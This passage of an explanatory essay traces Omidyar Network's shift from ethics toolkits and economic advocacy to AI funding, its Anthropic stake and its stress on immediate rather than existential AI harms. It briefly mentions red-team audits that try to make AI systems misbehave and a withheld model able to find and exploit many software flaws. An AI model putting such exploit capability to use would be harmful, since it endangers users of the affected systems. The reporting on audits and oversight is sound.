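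That August, the Lab and the Institute for the Future, a think tank in Palo Alto, released the Ethical OS, a set of checklists, scenarios and exercises about eight kinds of risk, including disinformation and addiction. The law firm Foley Hoag reported that 20 companies had already tried it. Omidyar Network also commissioned Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics to produce ethics training materials for technology companies. To reach future engineers, it joined Mozilla and two other funders in backing a competition for courses that teach ethics within computer science. Northeastern University's *Responsible Computer Science Challenge* reports $3.5 million in prizes between December 2018 and April 2021.

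In 2020 the firm replaced the Ethical OS with the Ethical Explorer, a free pack of cards and exercises. Built In's *The Responsible Tech Movement Just Got Its Field Guide* says the pack was meant to help product managers and engineers make a business case for responsible technology. The pack covers risks including surveillance, algorithmic bias and "outsize power".

No evidence has surfaced that either toolkit changed a product. The 20 pilots show only that companies were interested. An employee who sees a danger may also lack the authority to give up the revenue that comes with it. Jay Coen Gilbert co-founded B Lab, a group funded by Omidyar Network that certifies socially responsible companies. He thought that even well-meaning chief executives usually give way when their intentions conflict with their incentives. A product manager with a pack of cards has less power than a chief executive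 to resist those incentives.

As part of its antitrust work, the firm published a series of policy papers in 2020 on anticompetitive practices at Facebook and Google and the harm they had caused. Kubzansky wrote that the papers were meant to inform congressional hearings and support investigations by the states. They were therefore addressed to people who could force a company to change without relying on its goodwill. Federal and state authorities sued both companies before the end of that year, but the lawsuits are weak evidence of the firm's influence because investigators were at work before the papers appeared. Omidyar Network also funded antitrust groups such as the Open Markets Institute, and contributed with Ford, Hewlett and others to a $10 million fund for research and campaigns against corporate power.

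### What critics said

Scott Walter, president of the conservative Capital Research Center, argued that if rich critics of capitalism think their money is so tainted, they should give it up. "Let's redistribute it," he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He was talking about the Ford Foundation, but his point applies equally to a fortune from eBay. Omidyar Network's stock answer appears in its *Reimagining Capitalism*: "We are capitalists who know that capitalism is fundamentally broken." That is a fair reply to a charge of hypocrisy, since people can profit from rules they think are bad. Walter's jibe about redistribution is harder to answer. Published estimates of Omidyar's fortune rose from $11.7 billion in February 2019 to just over $17 billion in September 2020, and the $35 million commitment was about 0.2 percent of the second figure.

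James Piereson, a conservative scholar who runs the William E. Simon Foundation, disputed the diagnosis. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the market revolution of the 1980s had raised living standards for most Americans, and that people could work on poverty or climate change "without throwing out the market system". Omidyar Network had not proposed doing so, and in 2018 Kubzansky had called markets the best option anyone knew of. The disagreement is over who got the gains. According to American Compass, a conservative think tank that Omidyar Network funds, US output per person rose 92 percent between 1979 and 2019 while wages for nonsupervisory workers rose 9 percent.

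Veronique de Rugy, a libertarian economist at George Mason University, objected that people who want a bigger government imagine it will be painless. Omidyar Network had acknowledged one cost in its paper on workers, which was that stronger bargaining power could give companies more reason to replace people with AI.

The left has criticized the strategy less, and no prominent critic there seems to have attacked it by name. One reason may be that many of the most likely critics were receiving grants from the firm. According to Krieg, in *Nurturing new frames on the economy*, an article for the firm, some people asked in 2019 why the firm should bother with capitalism at all. Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, came closest to developing this kind of argument, in an otherwise sympathetic article for Empirics Asia. He doubted that a system built to preserve itself would change without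 a fight, and he expected the lobbies that capitalism had created to resist fiercely.

Critics of the firm's politics worried more about who was paying. After the Maine vote, one opponent of the measure complained in Mainebiz of "out-of-state activists and wealthy super-donors with a national agenda". Felicia Wong, head of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank funded by Omidyar Network, conceded "a lot of overlap" between the funders' agenda and that of progressive Democrats. The firm can point to its grants to American Compass and to its public list, and Kramer's history shows that conservative donors did the same thing first. But the precedent shows only that donors can have this much influence, and citizens who learn from disclosure who is trying to persuade them still have no say in it. The objection is weakest for ballot measures, where voters made the final decision and twice went against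 the firm.

It is also very hard to tell whether any of this works. William Schambra of the Hudson Institute argued that a century of philanthropy aimed at root causes had permanently solved almost no social problems. Kramer granted that the effort might take decades, go backward at times and be hard to measure, but asked what other institution would try. But if so, no early failure can count against the strategy.

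By 2022 the early signs were mixed. Jennifer Harris, who had led Hewlett's economic program, was working on international economic policy in the Biden White House. But Build Back Better, the large spending bill that many of the grantees had championed, had failed in the Senate.

After spending $10 million on its work on economic ideas, Omidyar Network had that work evaluated. Williams and Stienon report in *Sharing our Learning and Updated Strategy* that the 45 interviews, mostly conducted in confidence by an outside evaluator, broadly supported the firm's choices. The evaluation also found that the firm's attempts to change public narratives "lacked strategic clarity" and that joining one-off campaigns late achieved little. The firm revised its plans and committed another $18 million. Most of the people interviewed were grantees or others in the firm's network. Their opinions can help improve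 a strategy, but they cannot show whether Americans had begun to think differently about the economy. The firm could judge its old investments more crudely, by whether the companies repaid their investors.

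## How far did the new strategy shape its work on AI?

Omidyar Network was funding work on the ethics of AI more than a year before Kubzansky took over. In January 2017 it put $10 million into a new Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, according to Johnson's *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics* (2017). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave the same amount, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center were the fund's anchor institutions.

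The donors worried that algorithms were already influencing the news people read and the loans they could get, often without their knowledge. They wanted philosophers, faith leaders, economists and lawyers to help shape AI alongside engineers. So the firm's interest in AI, and its belief that too few people were making the decisions, cannot have come from the new strategy.

Johnson does not mention monopoly or trade unions when describing the fund, and refers to policymakers as people to consult without suggesting that they should pass laws. Those concerns entered the firm's technology work with the restructuring.

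### Kubzansky's case for public control

In 2022, the year before generative AI came to dominate public debate, Omidyar Network's *Our Vision for a Responsible Tech Future* traced technology's problems to the laissez-faire thinking that the firm's 2020 paper on capitalism had attacked. It argued that this thinking let companies keep the gains and left society with the harms. It called for business models based on the public interest, and for "meaningful oversight".

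Kubzansky made a longer argument in *Reimagining Our High-Tech World*, the cover story of the Fall 2023 issue of the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Omidyar Network sponsored free access to it. Kubzansky argued that the United States had let digital technology spread without deciding what kind of society it should serve, and that Americans should decide that first and then make technology fit. The magazine's editor noted in the introduction that most earlier campaigns had taken on one problem at a time, such as social media, whereas Kubzansky wanted to treat digital technology as a single system.

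Kubzansky's history of that system matched the one already used in the firm's economic program. In this account, the digital industry grew up when free-market ideas were at their peak, so officials left it alone. Venture capitalists then pushed start-ups to put growth above everything else, which made them more accountable to investors than to users or workers. By August 2022 the five biggest technology companies were worth almost $8.5 trillion and were spending about $69 million a year on lobbying. Kubzansky's remedies included stronger competition policy, compulsory openness, a more diverse workforce, and treating personal data more like a public good than a commodity. He admired the European Union's two recent laws on digital services and digital markets.

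He answered the objection that regulation kills innovation by saying that financial technology attracts a great deal of venture capital even though banking is heavily regulated. Drug companies also work under strict rules, and they developed and rolled out mRNA vaccines in under nine months. These examples show that rules and new products can coexist, but not that rules have no drawbacks. The vaccines also had emergency approval and a lot of public money behind them.

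Kubzansky was less convincing on transparency. Developers of large language models had said it was too hard to share how their systems reach decisions, and he answered that "their claims are not credible", because companies already file financial data in a public government database. But filing a document is much easier than explaining why a neural network gave a particular answer, which its developers mostly do not know themselves. He would have had a stronger case if he had asked for training data and test results, which developers do have.

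The essay also describes one of the firm's own failures. Omidyar Network was an early backer of Indie.vc, which made small investments in established start-ups without taking an initial stake, so that founders would feel less pressure to pay off their investors. Indie.vc closed because large investors were not interested. Its failure probably helps Kubzansky's case for public rules, since it suggests that gentler venture capital will not spread easily by example.

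### The $30 million commitment

In December 2023, Omidyar Network committed $30 million to work on generative AI. A month earlier, Vice President Kamala Harris had announced that ten foundations would put more than $200 million into AI in the public interest, and Axios described Omidyar Network's money as the first of that funding to go out. The $30 million was about as much as the firm's foundation had awarded in grants in all of 2022, but Axios did not report how many years it would cover.

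A spokesperson told Axios that the firm was worried about highly concentrated AI markets and about a Congress stuck in "learning mode". The money was meant to involve more kinds of people in developing and governing AI while promoting innovation and competition. Most of the first grants have a clear precedent in the programs of 2018 to 2020. The last column below is inferred from each grant's purpose.

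| Grantee | Purpose | Earlier work it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO Technology Institute, part of the main US union federation | Bring workers' experiences of AI to Congress and state legislatures | Worker power |
| Economic Security Project and Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | Design ways to govern AI, including public options | Antitrust, and the 2020 paper's call to rely less on markets |
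| Humane Intelligence | Expand its audits of AI systems, including exercises in which testers try to make them misbehave | Ethics toolkits for technology companies |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Hold assemblies where members of the public discuss what they want from AI | Pluralism, and the 2017 fund |

The union grant matches the new strategy most closely. It would have fitted easily into the worker power program, and the 2017 fund seems unlikely to have made it. The work on public options (publicly provided services that people can use instead of private ones) also follows from the firm's economic ideas. The assemblies are weaker evidence of the strategy's influence, since the donors of 2017 already wanted to hear from more people.

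Humane Intelligence looks like an improvement on the earlier toolkits, which relied on a company's own employees. An outside auditor can find an actual fault and has no job at the company to lose.

### Buying into Anthropic

A few months later, Omidyar Network bought a small stake in Anthropic, one of the companies it wanted to see regulated. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* gives the fullest account, though Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation have both sponsored ImpactAlpha projects, and Ford is also an investor in ImpactAlpha.

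Soon after OpenAI's board fell out with its chief executive in November 2023, Kubzansky heard that a rival, Anthropic, was raising money. Former OpenAI staff who were worried about safety had founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Kubzansky called someone he knew there and asked whether the company would like a shareholder who cared about its mission as well as the returns. He was apparently too late for that round, but he soon got a call about another opportunity. The estate of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its nearly 30 million Anthropic shares.

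Kubzansky phoned Darren Walker, Ford's president, and then the heads of nearly a dozen other foundations. A couple pulled out because their teams saw little social benefit. He recalled them saying, "They've got so much money. What do they need our money for?" Others could not get approval before the auction deadline.

Ford put in $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. Together they bought just under 250,000 shares for $7.5 million, or about $30 a share, which is consistent with the $884 million paid for the whole block. Omidyar Network (2024) announced a purchase of "just under 50,000 shares" in a sentence that could be read as covering all three buyers, but the figure must be the firm's own holding, since 50,000 shares at $30 each cost $1.5 million. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*, from spring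 2026, put the combined stake at $5 million, which was Ford's part alone. ImpactAlpha's *SpaceX, Anthropic IPOs set to unlock billions in liquidity for impact LPs*, from June 2026, went back to $7.5 million, which the share counts support.

Kubzansky mainly asked that workers "have a seat at the table" when companies introduce AI. He imagined Anthropic giving its customers a guide to doing this well. He accepted that AI would make some jobs redundant, but thought it could make others more valuable and better paid. He also liked Anthropic's structure. It is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits, and a trust with no financial interest in the company appoints some of its directors. Kubzansky hoped sympathetic shareholders would help the company keep its promises.

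The stake seems unlikely to give the three buyers much leverage. They got no side agreements and had less than 1 percent of the FTX block, while Amazon alone had paid $4 billion for its shares in Anthropic. Their money went to the FTX estate rather than to Anthropic, so the company had no reason to feel indebted to them. All three said they would sell if Anthropic betrayed its values, but selling such a small stake would do little beyond generating bad press. Omidyar Network itself had praised the trust for creating "a buffer against direct investor influence", which also limits the influence of well-meaning investors.

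Control has since become more concentrated. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust elects a majority of the board. Kubzansky had said in 2024 that "we're under no illusions" about influence. ImpactAlpha reported in 2026 that the stake had given the investors a better view of the industry, but no evidence has surfaced that Anthropic changed a policy because of them.

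By May 2026 the Anthropic shares were worth about 20 times what the three buyers had paid, based on the price of $589.01 a share that Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists for Anthropic's funding round that month. At that price, Omidyar Network's shares were worth about $29 million, nearly as much as its whole 2023 commitment to generative AI. ImpactAlpha reported in June 2026 that the stake had grown more than 30-fold, which looks too high given the Forge price.

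Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold shares at $83, and they closed at $88.30 on November 20, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The company must have split its stock after May, so multiplying the 2024 share count by the new price would not give the stake's value. But Anthropic was worth about $1.2 trillion that day, up from $965 billion in May, so the stake has probably held its value or gained. Most existing shareholders had agreed not to sell right away, and the next large release of shares was due on December 15. So far, none of the three has been reported to have sold.

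### Technology becomes the whole program

In July 2024, Omidyar Network announced that it would give up its three-part program of technology, the economy and belonging (its later name for pluralism) and focus on technology's role in society. Omidyar Network (2024) described the change as a response to generative AI "bursting onto the tech scene" and to the limited time to decide how society would govern it.

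Much of the old work continued if it related to technology. The firm would still support privacy, competition and online safety. Worker power continued as a campaign for employees to have a say in how their workplaces use technology. Belonging became an effort to widen the range of people who finance, build and govern technology. The firm also promised to return to its pre-2018 practice of investing in technology companies with new ideas about how to run themselves. The Anthropic purchase a few months earlier had been an investment of this kind.

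The announcement was less clear about what the firm would stop funding, and did not name the programs it was leaving. The firm ruled out technology for the United Nations' development goals, software to help nonprofits, and neighboring fields such as robotics and gene editing. It would keep its focus on the United States. Economic work with no connection to technology, such as taxing high incomes or replacing neoliberalism in universities, no longer had an obvious place. Cultivating Repair, a program on healing social divisions, would keep its grants until it became part of a separate fund. The firm set aside a quarter of its program budget for 2025, the first full year under the new strategy, to pay for leaving other fields. This generous sum would go to groups losing support, as unrestricted grants to ease the change.

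### How much generative AI explains

Generative AI did more to determine the timing and scale of Omidyar Network's AI work than anything the organization decided in 2018. Funders with different histories, which had not spent five years on reimagining capitalism, also moved into AI. In October 2025, Omidyar Network joined Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition whose members also include the Mellon Foundation and the Doris Duke Charitable Foundation, both known for supporting the arts and humanities. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. Omidyar Network's share of the $500 million is not known.

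The strategy better explains what the firm chose to fund once it began working on AI. In 2023 the firm already had relationships with unions, antitrust groups and advocates of public provision, and a theory that connected them. If it had kept its 2017 outlook, it would probably have spent more on university research and on ethics training for engineers. By 2025 its choices were less distinctive, since "work" was on the list shared by the whole coalition.

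The purchase of Anthropic shares fits the strategy least well. It came about through a phone call and a bankruptcy auction, and it used Omidyar Network's older methods. Under the firm's 2016 grading system, it would have counted as an ordinary commercial investment. The request about workers was the only part that clearly came from the program Kubzansky had built.

### Jawando and Project Alexandria

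On March 11, 2026, Omidyar Network (2026) named Michele Jawando its next chief executive, in what it called a planned succession. Jawando is a civil rights lawyer who had worked in Congress, at Google and at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. She joined the firm in 2021 to run its programs and became president in 2025. The firm describes her as a central architect of its current strategy, so a sharp change of direction seems unlikely.

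Kubzansky left to start an organization that would "shape AI investment for the public good". That spring, he told an impact investing conference that it would be a network of investors with an affiliated fund. ImpactAlpha reported that its code name was Project Alexandria. The organization plans to invest in tools for checking AI systems, such as algorithm audits and deepfake detection, and to press for regulation. Kubzansky complained that a "professional industry" wanted people to think AI was too complicated for them, and urged investors to get involved in everything from data centers to health care applications.

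No name, launch date or size for the venture has been made public. A similar fund, Mozilla Ventures, already exists. The Mozilla Foundation set up the $35 million fund about three years earlier, and it has made some 55 investments, several in companies that work on trustworthy AI. But ImpactAlpha counted few dedicated funds in the field. The plan combines the two halves of Kubzansky's career, because it relies on companies to supply the safeguards and on governments to create demand for them.

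### Immediate harms and catastrophic ones

Nearly all this money goes toward harms that people can already see, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. Omidyar Network chose this focus openly. Before the 2023 commitment, it hired the consultancy FGS Global to run focus groups. The resulting advice was to put "racial bias, deepfakes and protecting IP" ahead of existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end human control over the future. Focus groups are a good way to learn what worries people, but a poor way to learn how likely a catastrophe is.

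Kubzansky's 2023 essay took a similar view, contrasting "grand claims of existential risk" with "real concerns about racial bias and disinformation". He quoted the statement in which more than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers had called the risk of extinction a global priority, but as evidence that even the industry wanted rules. He also thought that fear of extinction added to a feeling that nobody could change technology's course. He may be right about that, but it doesn't affect whether the signatories were right about the danger.

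The firm therefore leaves to others, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), most of the research on keeping very capable systems under human control and on stopping people from using them for mass harm. The two areas of work overlap, because independent audits and a competent regulator would help with both these risks and the ones the firm focuses on. Omidyar Network also owns shares in a company founded because of fears that the firm treats as secondary in its grantmaking.

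Some AI harms that once seemed distant have also become more immediate. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release after finding that it could discover thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them within hours. ImpactAlpha opened its report on Kubzansky's new venture with that decision and noted that no regulator had required it.
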